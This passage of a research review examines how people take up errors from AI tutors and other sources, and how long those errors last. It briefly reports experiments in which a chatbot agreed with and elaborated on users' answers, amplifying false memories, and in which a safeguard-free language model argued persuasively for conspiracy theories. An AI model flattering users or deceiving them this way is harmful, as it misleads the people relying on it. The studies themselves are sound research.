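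*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) repeated the task in medical training and again found extra errors on cases the AI got wrong, both while trainees used the AI and afterwards. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same trainees were slightly more accurate afterwards on cases the AI had got right. An overall score could therefore have hidden the learned error. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people, in which interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgements more biased, and more so than interacting with other people did.

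### Why a consistent error can teach a rule

All 60 of the AI's labels in the first table fit one simple rule, that an image is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. The correct rule fits only 50, so someone who forgot the instructions and learned only from the labels would do best to adopt the 40% rule. That rule also makes evenly split images positive, the answer participants leaned toward.

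If the AI made the same number of errors but scattered them at random, each of the six types of image would get fewer than two wrong labels out of ten on average. The correct rule would still predict 50 of the 60 labels, while the "at least 40%" rule would predict only about 43, so someone who learned from these labels would still do best with the correct rule. Scattered errors can waste people's time and lower their trust, but they don't lead people towards any particular wrong idea.

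Vicente and Matute suggest that systematic errors may affect people more deeply than occasional random ones. None of their experiments included a group that saw random errors, so they have not tested this. A direct test would have two groups work with an AI that makes ten errors, and then work without it. For one group, all ten errors would be on one type of image, while for the other they would be spread across the types.

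Language models make both consistent errors and isolated ones. In Munich, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable as a number of children in 30 pieces of feedback, a consistent mistake that a whole class could have learned. An arithmetic slip in a single worked solution gives students no rule to learn. This may partly explain why the faulty mathematics feedback in the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues did so little visible harm, since the errors came from a language model and nobody had designed them to be consistent.

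A single explanation can also teach a false rule. If a tutor says that a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data, a student can apply that error to every interval she sees. The number of errors a tutor makes may therefore matter less than whether they are general enough for students to apply to other problems.

### Whether warnings reduce uptake

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the tissue task to test whether warning people beforehand would stop them from picking up the AI's error. In Experiment 1, they told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The true error rate was 16.7%. In Experiments 2 and 3, the warning was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives error rates on the type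 of image the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment and group | People | First 60 images | Next 25 images, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
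| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The two messages in Experiment 1 contain the same information, and the study does not show that one works better than the other. The unaided error rates of the groups that read them differ by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 15. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without a figure only during the second half of working with the AI. After the AI was gone, the groups did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute's conclusion that emphasising errors reduced the acquisition of bias is therefore too strong for this experiment alone.

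Students who received no figure made the most errors of the three groups, even though their estimate of how often the AI was wrong, 22%, was the most accurate. Knowing an AI's error rate apparently does little to protect someone who doesn't know where the errors are.

Experiment 2 provides better evidence. Warned participants made about half as many errors as the others. This effect was significant over the whole task (p = 0.005), and there was no sign that it disappeared after the AI was removed. But everyone in this experiment used the AI, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors people would have made without it.

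Experiment 3 added a control group who never had the AI. In the unaided phase, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the control group, and the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute conclude from this that the warning reduced uptake. This reasoning is weak because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. The error rates were 24% in the unwarned group, 15% in the warned group and 6% in the control group. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, the warned group's rate was 9 percentage points below the unwarned group's (95% confidence interval about 0 to 18) and 9 points above the control group's (about 2 to 16). If the warning reduced uptake, it probably still left a good deal of it in place.

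In all three experiments, people who had read that the AI makes errors later repeated roughly 40% to 60% fewer of its errors when working alone than people who had read no such warning. The individual comparisons are imprecise, but they agree, so the warnings probably had some benefit. In the first two experiments, the warnings had no significant effect on how people labelled the evenly split images, so there is less evidence that they stop an error from spreading to new cases.

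In Experiment 3, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI (32% against 35%), but the gap between warned and unwarned participants was wider after the AI was gone. If that pattern is real, some warned participants followed the labels without adopting the rule behind them. A warning that has no effect on acceptance, like the one Kıyak and colleagues showed to medical students, could still affect what people remember.

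Participants could also heed these warnings easily, because they already knew how to classify the images. Someone who distrusts an AI tutor on a new topic has no method of her own to use instead.

### Correct labels with wrong reasons

*Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to tutoring because its AI gave reasons. The study analysed the answers of 160 people in the United States who classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants read a correct description of each style, classified six photographs alone, classified twelve with whatever help their group received, and then classified six new ones alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

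GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, wrote the explanations. All the labels were correct, but for one group the researchers instructed the model to make a "right answer, wrong reason" error by giving a misleading explanation that used real elements of the picture but didn't fit the label. For example, it might justify the label "Art Nouveau" by pointing to features typical of Art Deco.

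| Help received (40 people per group) | Twelve photographs with help | Six photographs alone | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.83% | 51.25% | 57.20% |
| Labels only | 87.92% | 65.42% | 62.38% |
| Labels with wrong reasons | 86.04% | 63.33% | 54.58% |
| Labels with correct reasons | 92.50% | 72.50% | 60.00% |

Spitzer and colleagues report a "misinformation effect" that impairs people's ability to do the task themselves. Their main evidence is that people who read incorrect explanations scored 9 points lower on the unaided test than people who read correct ones. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value for this gap is 0.085, which they call significant because they use a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. They also used a one-sided significance test, which can detect only harm. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to 20 points.

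Part of the gap seems to have existed before anyone read an explanation. Improvement from the first test to the last differed by only 2.5 points between the two groups (p = 0.97), so the correct-reasons group started almost 7 points ahead. A starting difference of that size can easily arise by chance with 40 people per group and six photographs each. Because the first test is so noisy, the starting difference shouldn't be subtracted in full, and the best estimate of the effect is probably between 2.5 and 9 points.

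The result again depends on the comparison group. People who read wrong reasons scored 12 points higher on the unaided test than people who had no AI, and only 2 points lower than people who saw labels alone. Those who read the wrong reasons had also seen twelve photographs labeled with the correct style, so they could learn what Georgian buildings look like without believing the reasons.

Spitzer and colleagues also treat the fall in accuracy after the AI disappeared as a sign of poor retention. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points in the wrong-reasons group, but it also fell by 22.5 points in the labels-only group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that people may score lower without a tool only because they no longer have it, not because using it changed them. Here the AI had supplied labels that were always correct, and losing them explains most of the fall.

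The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. A language model scored their correctness from 0 to 5, and the table shows the scores as percentages. People who read wrong reasons scored lowest. They averaged about 0.4 points out of 5 below people who saw only labels, a significant difference (p = 0.046), but they were not significantly below people who had correct reasons (p = 0.104) or no AI (p = 0.241). They identified buildings about as well as the labels-only group but described the styles less accurately, as one would expect if they had learned from the pictures and been misled by the text.

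A low correctness score doesn't show that someone repeated a false reason, since leaving out a true feature also lowers the score. Spitzer and colleagues could check for repeated errors by counting how often people attributed a feature to the style that the AI had wrongly linked it to. Participants had also read correct descriptions at the start and could reopen them while working with the AI. One high-scoring answer closely follows those descriptions, including the list of building materials, so some of the scores may reflect memory of the descriptions.

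The experiment suggests that wrong reasons are probably less useful than correct ones and may leave people with a poorer account of what they have learned, a much smaller claim than its title implies. It does not show that people would have been better off without the AI, or that they learned a particular false rule. The model generated a separate misleading explanation for each photograph, so there may have been no consistent rule to learn. A tutor that gave the same false reason every time could do more damage.

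### Physicians who saw evidence against the AI

People might discard an AI's error once they see that it doesn't fit the facts. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for a fictitious disease. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The classification was meaningless, because both groups recovered equally often. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 to 100.

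| | Highly sensitive | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The treatment's true effectiveness is the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients. In Experiment 1, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, a difference of 50 points. In Experiment 2, 70% of both groups recovered, so the treatment had no effect. In both experiments, physicians rated the treatment about 20 points more effective for the patients whom the AI had called highly sensitive.

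Believing the AI also left the physicians with less evidence that could have corrected them. In Experiment 1, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. A student who trusts a false rule might similarly avoid the problems that would show it is wrong.

Some of this deference may have been reasonable, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and the instructions did not mention that the AI might be unreliable. Each physician also saw only about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, so chance alone could easily produce a difference in recovery rates of 20 percentage points or more. A physician who gave some weight to both the AI's label and the outcomes could sensibly have concluded that the groups differed a little. The high ratings for a useless treatment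 in Experiment 2 are harder to excuse, though people often overrate such treatments when most patients recover anyway.

The labels stayed on the screen throughout, and the final questions used the AI's categories. The study therefore shows that people can fail to reject an AI's false claim despite evidence against it, but it does not show whether they keep using the claim without the AI. No group saw the patients without labels or with labels from another source, so the result may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public.

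### From labels to explanations

The tissue experiments are the best evidence so far that people can take up an AI's error. The researchers chose the error, assigned people to groups at random, then removed the AI and checked whether people made the same error. In Experiments 2 and 3 of the 2023 paper, people who had used the AI made it far more often than people who had not. But most of this evidence comes from one task and overlapping research teams, and the task differs from learning a concept in several ways.

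Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study was "not consistent with medical imaging". The task is even less like a statistics lesson, because participants only had to judge which colour was more common to classify tissue. The AI shifted that judgement for images fairly close to the dividing line. The evenly split images test whether the shift extends to a neighbouring case, but not whether a person would apply a false idea to problems that look quite different, as someone with a misconception about confidence intervals might do with opinion polls and drug trials.

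The AI also never stated its false rule or gave a reason for it. Participants could have absorbed the rule without being able to put it into words, and might still have recited the correct one if asked. By contrast, a student who reads a false explanation can state the tutor's claim immediately but may not be able to use it on a new problem. An explanation also gives her something to check against a textbook, which a label alone doesn't.

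The tissue task may underestimate the danger, because participants had learned the correct rule minutes earlier and had shown they could use it, so the AI had to override something they knew. A beginner who asks a tutor what a confidence interval is may have no such knowledge to override. On the other hand, the task may overstate the danger, because the unaided images came right after the assisted ones, when the AI's labels were still fresh. Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but none of these experiments tested people even a day later.

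## How long a learned error lasts

A student may take an exam weeks after using the tutor. By then she may have forgotten the tutor's error, seen a correction, or repeated the error so often that she feels she has always known it. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI tutor taught students a false concept and researchers tested them on it weeks later. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how AI affects people's memories and beliefs, and from older research on how people learn false facts.

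### Delayed tests in studies of AI tutoring

Delayed tests are uncommon even in trials where the tutoring is meant to be correct. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school applicants, measured only immediate gains. In the Turkish high school trial, students took each exam in the same session as the practice. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the paper on the LearnLM trial, says that measuring longer-term effects would need a different design.

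*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) surveys randomised trials that compared students with and without AI on a test taken without it. None of its seven conditions for including a trial required a delay before the test. One trial, with 69 people learning to code, tested them again after a week. Another used an end-of-term physics exam. The groups with AI differed from those without it by 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations on that exam, and the differences were not statistically significant.

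Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks. The students attempted problems with an AI, then had a lesson and took a test. For follow-up, Akgun and Toker randomly assigned them to spaced recall practice adapted to each student, spaced recall practice on a fixed plan, or AI-supported study that students directed themselves. They concluded that lasting learning depends on how the later practice is structured. The same may be true of errors, in which case a student's homework in the following weeks could greatly affect how long an error lasts.

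Researchers can test students later more easily by including the test in their ordinary work. In the online mathematics course that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses, one in every 30 items in certain sessions is an extra question on earlier material, assigned at random by the software. Students answered these questions under supervision and without AI, and retention fell on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve. Nobody planted errors in this course, and the likely cause is missed practice, as in Turkey. But researchers could also use such questions to check for a tutor's error months after students saw it.

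### False memories one week later

The closest AI experiment with a delayed test is about eyewitnesses. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Each of them answered in a survey, to a chatbot with a fixed script, or to a chatbot that used a language model to agree with their answers and elaborate on them.

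The table shows how many of the five possible false memories people had, as a percentage.

| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

False memories from the last chatbot "remained constant" over the week, as Chan and colleagues say (bottom row), but the control group's nearly doubled. The difference between the two groups, which is what the chatbot added, fell from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. If there were 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from about 7 to 26 points. Much of the effect therefore lasted a week, but perhaps a third of it had gone.

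The control group may have got worse because people forgot the film and guessed more. The memory test could also have contributed, because everyone answered the same questions both times, and a question about a detail can suggest that the detail was in the film.

People who watched a film of a robbery cannot work out from general principles whether the robber came by car, so once their memory of the film fades, they have nothing to check the false detail against. A student with a false idea about confidence intervals can still check it against a textbook or another problem, if she thinks to.

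### Wrong answers that people remember from tests

Psychologists studied how people acquire false information long before chatbots existed. Most of the experiments below use single facts rather than concepts, and their delayed tests usually come about a week later.

Students can take up errors from a multiple-choice test, because each question shows them several wrong answers, usually plausible ones. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave people a multiple-choice test and later a general knowledge test that required them to produce the answers themselves. Taking the first test helped them overall, but the more wrong options they had read, the less it helped and the more often they gave one of those options as an answer, even though Roediger and Marsh had warned them not to guess.

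Fazio, Agarwal and colleagues (2010), in *Memorial consequences of multiple-choice testing on immediate and delayed tests*, tested people immediately and a week after studying, with different questions each time. The benefit of the earlier multiple-choice test and the harm from its wrong options both shrank over the week, but neither disappeared.

In a review, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) attribute the returning errors to faulty reasoning rather than to wrong options becoming familiar. A student who reasons her way to option C is more likely to remember it as the answer than if she had only read it. If so, a tutor's false explanation could last longer in memory than a false answer alone, because the explanation supplies the faulty reasoning. The review also concludes that the benefits of testing outweigh this harm, but that may not be true for every student. In *Memorial Consequences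 of Answering SAT II Questions*, which used retired US admissions questions on biology, chemistry and history, undergraduates who did badly on the first test gained less from taking it.

In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), Butler and Roediger had people study passages and take a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. On a later test, both kinds of feedback increased correct answers and made people less likely to answer with wrong options from the first test.

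Correcting an error does not always stop people from repeating it, according to *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, a set of three experiments with true/false tests. Some people later gave a false statement as their answer even though the researchers had told them it was false and supplied the correct information, though this was fairly rare. People repeated false statements more often when they took the true/false test after studying the material than when they took it before, even though those who had already studied were less likely to accept the false statements during the test.

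That result raises a doubt about Tiffany Li's suggestion that teachers save error-prone chatbots for revision, because students might be more likely to repeat the errors they saw then in the exam. A true/false item is very different from a conversation, so the result is only a reason to test the suggestion before relying on it.

### Errors that people learn despite knowing better

*Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then took a general knowledge test. People gave the false claims as answers, and did so more often after reading the stories repeatedly. They often knew that they were drawing on the stories. But reading a false claim also made them more likely to believe that they had known it before the experiment, even when people rarely gave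 that answer without reading the story.

Asking students where they learned a mistake could mislead researchers. A student might sincerely answer that she had always believed it, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the tutor didn't cause it.

*Creating illusions of knowledge* (Lisa Fazio and others, 2013) tested people's general knowledge two weeks before giving them stories that contained errors. People later repeated the story errors on questions they had earlier answered correctly, even with the highest level of confidence. The stories increased these errors as much for facts people had known as for facts they had not.

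This is compatible with the earlier evidence that knowledge helps people notice errors, because people have to use their knowledge while reading, and they apparently don't when they read a story. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), warning readers that the stories contained errors made no difference, and neither did simplifying the language to leave them more attention for checking. Having readers mark errors as they read reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Students may read a tutor's message more critically than fiction because they intend to use it, or less critically because they expect a tutor to be right.

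Someone can believe a false fact about an inventor for years because it has few consequences, but a false concept affects many problems, and each is a chance to practise the error or discover it. Courses do not reliably help students discover it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites a study by Yates and Marek in which students often left introductory biology courses with more misconceptions than they started with, yet were convinced that they knew the content. It suggests that their teachers' own misconceptions may have contributed.

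### Why a retraction is often not enough

A student may still rely on a tutor's wrong explanation of confidence intervals after the tutor has retracted it. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found a similar effect in people who read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report blamed flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People could recall this correction but still referred to the flammable materials when they explained features of the fire, such as the thick smoke. They did so less when the correction also gave another cause.

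People can keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews two main explanations. People may never properly connect the correction with the original claim, or they may store both and later retrieve only the claim. Either way, retracting a claim without explaining what is true leaves nothing to replace it. A student who learns only that a 95% confidence interval does *not* contain 95% of the data still doesn't know what the 95% refers to.

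This favours refutation texts, which name the misconception, say that it is wrong and explain the correct idea. Such texts often work better than those that only state the truth. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) reviews earlier work and notes that the results vary between people and settings, perhaps because everyone reads the same argument whatever their reason for believing the myth. It cites an experiment in which teachers changed their minds more after reading refutations written to fit their own earlier answers.

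### Confident errors

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001), in *Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected*, found that people were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about. Participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence, saw the right answers and then took a retest.

The usual explanation for the hypercorrection effect is surprise, since people pay more attention to feedback that contradicts a firm belief. Fazio (2010), in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*, found that people better remembered the source of feedback after confident errors and unconfident correct answers, the two cases in which feedback is unexpected.

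Butler, Fazio and Marsh, in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011), asked people science questions, gave them the correct answers and retested half of them immediately and the other half a week later. After a week, people were still more likely to have corrected errors they had been confident about than those they had been less sure of. But they had forgotten some of the corrections, and when they got a question wrong again, they were more likely to repeat their original error if they had been confident about it.

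Fazio reports that confident errors stay corrected for a week. This can be true of most corrections even if students return to their old answers when the few others fail. The practical advice is the same in both cases. In an interview with Duke Today (2012), Butler recommended that students repeatedly practise recalling the correct answer so that they don't slip back into the old one.

Misleading explanations made the medical students in Teng's study more confident, so a correction might work unusually well on such students at first. But without practice, they could return to the error because of that same confidence.

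Surprise could also help people learn falsehoods. A student who is sure of a correct answer should be startled when her tutor calls it wrong, and might remember the tutor's false answer better as a result. Metcalfe and Eich tested this in *Memory and truth* by giving people true feedback on wrong answers and false feedback on right ones. In the first experiment, people's initial confidence correlated with their memory for true feedback at 0.29, which was clearly above zero, and with their memory for false feedback at 0.11, which was not. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because fewer than 30 people contributed to each correlation and the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

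### AI dialogue against myths about psychology

Corbett and Tangen tracked the effects of corrections for more than a week. They recruited 375 adults online who each believed at least one of 16 psychology myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Participants rated every statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) and explained why they believed the one they rated highest.

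Corbett and Tangen then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group discussed their strongest myth over three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, which had instructions to refute it. Another read a textbook-style passage on the same myth. A control group chatted with the AI about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone repeated the survey straight afterwards, after 10 days and after two months. These are the average ratings of each person's strongest myth, for those who completed all four surveys:

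| | Before | Straight after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Neutral AI chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The dialogue had a large effect, most of which remained two months later. Individual scores varied widely around the average of 57, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, so some people had probably abandoned the myth while others still firmly believed it.

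The AI's advantage over the textbook passage may have shrunk slightly over two months, or not at all. The AI group was 9.9 points below the textbook group straight after the intervention and 9.4 points below it two months later. After adjustment for people's initial ratings, the final gap was 8.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 17. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the advantage diminished with time, because the difference was significant at 10 days but not at two months, but their table gives little support for this.

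Compared with neutral chat, the dialogue lowered belief by 35 points at first, 29 after 10 days and 20 after two months. About two thirds of this narrowing came from the neutral group, whose ratings fell by 10 points although nobody had corrected them. The dialogue group's ratings rose by only 5 points. Some of the neutral group's fall is probably regression to the mean. When researchers pick each person's highest rating, they often catch one that was a little too high that day, and a later rating tends to be lower. Some people may also have looked up the myth after the survey drew their attention to it. It is therefore hard to say how much the correction itself faded.

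The experiment also can't separate the benefits of dialogue from those of direct refutation. Corbett and Tangen call the passages refutations, but describe them as addressing the myths "indirectly". A text that named the myth and argued against it might have done as well as the AI. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that a single tailored message worked about as well as a dialogue, which suggests that conversation adds little. The effect weakened greatly only when the AI was told to persuade without facts and arguments.

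The three interventions did not differ in how much they changed belief in the other 15 myths. Participants only rated statements, so the study did not test whether a teacher who stopped believing in "learning styles" would have planned a lesson differently.

### Whether errors from an AI would fade in the same way

Corbett and Tangen used AI dialogue to replace old false beliefs with true ones. After two months, the dialogue's effect relative to neutral chat was 58% of its initial size. Like those corrections, a tutor's error is a new belief learned in one sitting, so it might fade at a similar rate. An uptake of 20 percentage points would then shrink to about 12 over two months.

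The analogy depends on what the student believed before. If she had the correct idea, she can return to it as the error fades, and she will keep meeting it in her course. If she is a beginner, she has no earlier idea to return to, and forgetting the tutor's claim may leave her guessing. If she already had the misconception and the tutor confirmed it, the error is old and familiar, and time alone is unlikely to remove it. delMas and colleagues found that many statistics students start a course with the misconception.

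AI can raise people's belief in a false claim about as much as it can lower it, at least at first. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In their first study, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. However, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the truth, compared with 7% in the other direction.

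The misled participants then learned that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. This is the best evidence that people can give up an AI's falsehood, but the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes, covered every claim and included an admission of deceit. A student who hears the right definition in a lecture three weeks later may not realise that it contradicts what her tutor told her.

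Costello and colleagues corrected everyone immediately, so their experiment can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The evidence on how long true corrections last is mixed. According to Corbett and Tangen, an earlier experiment by Costello's team reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect persisted for two months. They suggest that conspiracy theories are connected, so doubts about one spread to others, whereas myths about psychology are isolated. A tutor's error about a central concept might also last longer if a student builds later topics on it, though it would then have more chances to cause noticeable problems.

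### How to measure durability

A suitable experiment would randomly assign students to see a planted error or a correct explanation, then count how often they give the target wrong answer on several unaided tests. But taking a test also improves memory of the material. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, people who took a memory test straight after reading fact-checking articles knew about 11 percentage points more of the details a week later than people who did not, even though they got no feedback on the first test. Testing can also reinforce errors. When Marsh, Meade and Roediger tested people a week after the stories, the effects were strongest for items that had also been on the first test. An experiment that repeats its questions could therefore make the error last longer than it otherwise would.

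Researchers can avoid most of this with three sets of questions that they rotate between groups:

| | Straight after tutoring | One week | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| Group 2 | Set B | Set C | Set A |
| Group 3 | Set C | Set A | Set B |
| Group 4 | No test | No test | Set A, B or C |

Half of each group would see the error. Rotating the question sets ensures that a change over time is not due to one set being easier. Comparing Group 4's results with the other groups' final results shows how much the earlier tests mattered, since even different questions on the same concept can remind students of it. Each set should contain some questions that resemble the tutor's example and some transfer questions. If uptake disappears on the questions that resemble the example but remains on the transfer questions, students have forgotten the example but kept the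 mistaken idea.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the exposed students were initially 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the target wrong answer to a question, and that after eight weeks 27% of them choose it, compared with 15% of the others. With 100 students in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 12-point difference runs from about 1 to 23, so the error might have almost vanished or not faded at all. With 500 in each group, it runs from about 7 to 17. Researchers would also need to recruit extra students to allow for dropouts, and check that the groups lose similar numbers. After two months, Corbett and Tangen had lost 20% of their neutral group but only 8% of their textbook group.

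Between tests, students will meet corrections from lectures, classmates or another chatbot. Researchers should record these, preferably from course materials and chat logs, and question students only after the final test, since asking "has anyone corrected you about confidence intervals?" is itself a hint. Comparing students who met a correction with those who didn't isn't enough, because diligent students will meet more corrections. Researchers would do better to give a correction to a random half of the students exposed to the error at a fixed time, such as after the one-week test, and check whether the correction still holds at eight weeks.

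Nobody seems to have left students with a false idea for eight weeks, perhaps partly because this is hard to justify in a course that counts towards their degree. If researchers instead used a topic outside the curriculum and corrected everyone at the end, students would rarely use the idea or hear it contradicted, so the experiment would measure how quickly they forget an error, not whether it survives a course.

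## When a wrong explanation helps learning

Mathematics teachers sometimes put a wrong solution on the board and ask the class to find the mistake. Experiments suggest this can help students a little, so a chatbot's mistakes might help them too.

### How an error can teach

A pupil might think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. If her worksheet shows an invented student giving that answer, with a note that it is wrong, she has a reason to reconsider her belief. She then has to work out that the 7 stands for seven tenths and the 2 for only two tenths, so the number of digits doesn't matter. Finally, she has to change her idea of decimals as well as this one answer, so that she can also compare 0.3 with 0.125 later.

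Correct examples may never force a student to distinguish the true rule from a false one. For example, 0.75 is larger than 0.3 under both the true rule and the false rule that longer decimals are larger. *The effect of worked examples on student learning and error anticipation in algebra* (Barbieri, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites Stellan Ohlsson's theory that explaining why an error is wrong helps learners identify the features of the problem that make it wrong.

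The process can fail at any point. A pupil who shares the mistaken belief, and has no note to warn her, does not notice the error. A pupil who knows that the answer is wrong may be unable to say why. *Interventions to Regulate Confusion during Learning* (Lehman, 2014) describes earlier observations of students using a computer tutor, in which those who resolved their confusion became engaged again, while those who didn't became frustrated and then bored. A pupil might also wrongly conclude that shorter decimals are larger, another well-documented misconception.

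### Worked examples that contain mistakes

A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step. An erroneous example is a worked example with at least one wrong step. Researchers usually tell students that there is an error or ask them to find and fix it.

*More confusion and frustration, better learning*, by Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, reviews the main experiments. Große and Renkl (2007) compared studying a mixture of correct and erroneous examples with studying only correct ones. The mixture helped students with good prior knowledge solve problems quite unlike those they had studied, but students with less knowledge did worse with it. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) had students compare correct and incorrect decimal examples, and found that students benefited regardless of prior knowledge. Richey and colleagues suggest that the comparison gave weaker students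 the support they needed. In algebra, Booth and colleagues (2013) found that studying errors improved conceptual understanding but not performance on problems similar to the examples.

The best-known evidence of a delayed benefit comes from a computer tutor for decimals. Adams, McLaren and colleagues studied 208 middle school pupils in *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (2014). Some pupils identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors, while others solved equivalent problems and received feedback. The groups' scores did not differ significantly straight afterwards, but a week later the error group scored 0.62 standard deviations higher. Those pupils were also better at judging which of their own test answers were right, although they liked the lessons less. The method helped pupils at different levels of ability,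 according to *Learning Math from Errors*, a Learning Scientists blog post about the study.

Richey and colleagues later pooled these data with those of another study, and Richey, McLaren and colleagues (2019), in *Confrustion in Learning from Erroneous Examples*, tried to replicate the result with new pupils. These are the average test scores:

| | Straight after: errors | Straight after: problem solving | One week later: errors | One week later: problem solving |
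|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data (598 pupils) | 67% | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Replication (174 pupils) | 59% | 62% | 62% | 63% |

In the pooled data, pupils who corrected errors had an advantage of 0.27 standard deviations on the delayed test, less than half what the first study found. The advantage also varied across the four misconceptions the lessons covered. On questions about whether decimals such as 0.06 are less than zero, pupils who corrected errors improved by 15 points, compared with 8 points for the others. On decimal addition, where a common mistake is 1.9 + 0.2 = 1.11, both groups improved by 11 points.

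The replication found no delayed benefit. After adjustment for initial scores, the problem-solving group did slightly better immediately after the lessons (p = 0.045), and the groups did not differ significantly a week later. Richey and colleagues suspect that they made the lessons less effective by rewriting the explanation options in more precise mathematical language, for example by replacing "longer decimals are larger" with a sentence about digits to the right of the decimal point. They had not yet tested this explanation, but it is plausible because pupils took longer than in the earlier studies. If a change of wording can remove the benefit, a chatbot's accidental errors are unlikely to produce it reliably.

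The errors themselves may not have caused the original benefit either. Pupils in the error groups of the earlier studies spent nearly twice as long on the lessons as the other pupils and answered more questions that required explanations. They might have gained as much from spending that time explaining correct solutions.

In these studies, software that inferred confusion and frustration from pupils' actions detected more of both in the error groups. But the pupils who seemed most confused did worse on later tests, even after adjustment for their initial scores. The software relied partly on counting wrong attempts, so it may have been measuring difficulty with decimals as much as emotion. Either way, the extra confusion that Steinbach and colleagues found among learners given faulty feedback is not in itself evidence that the errors helped them learn.

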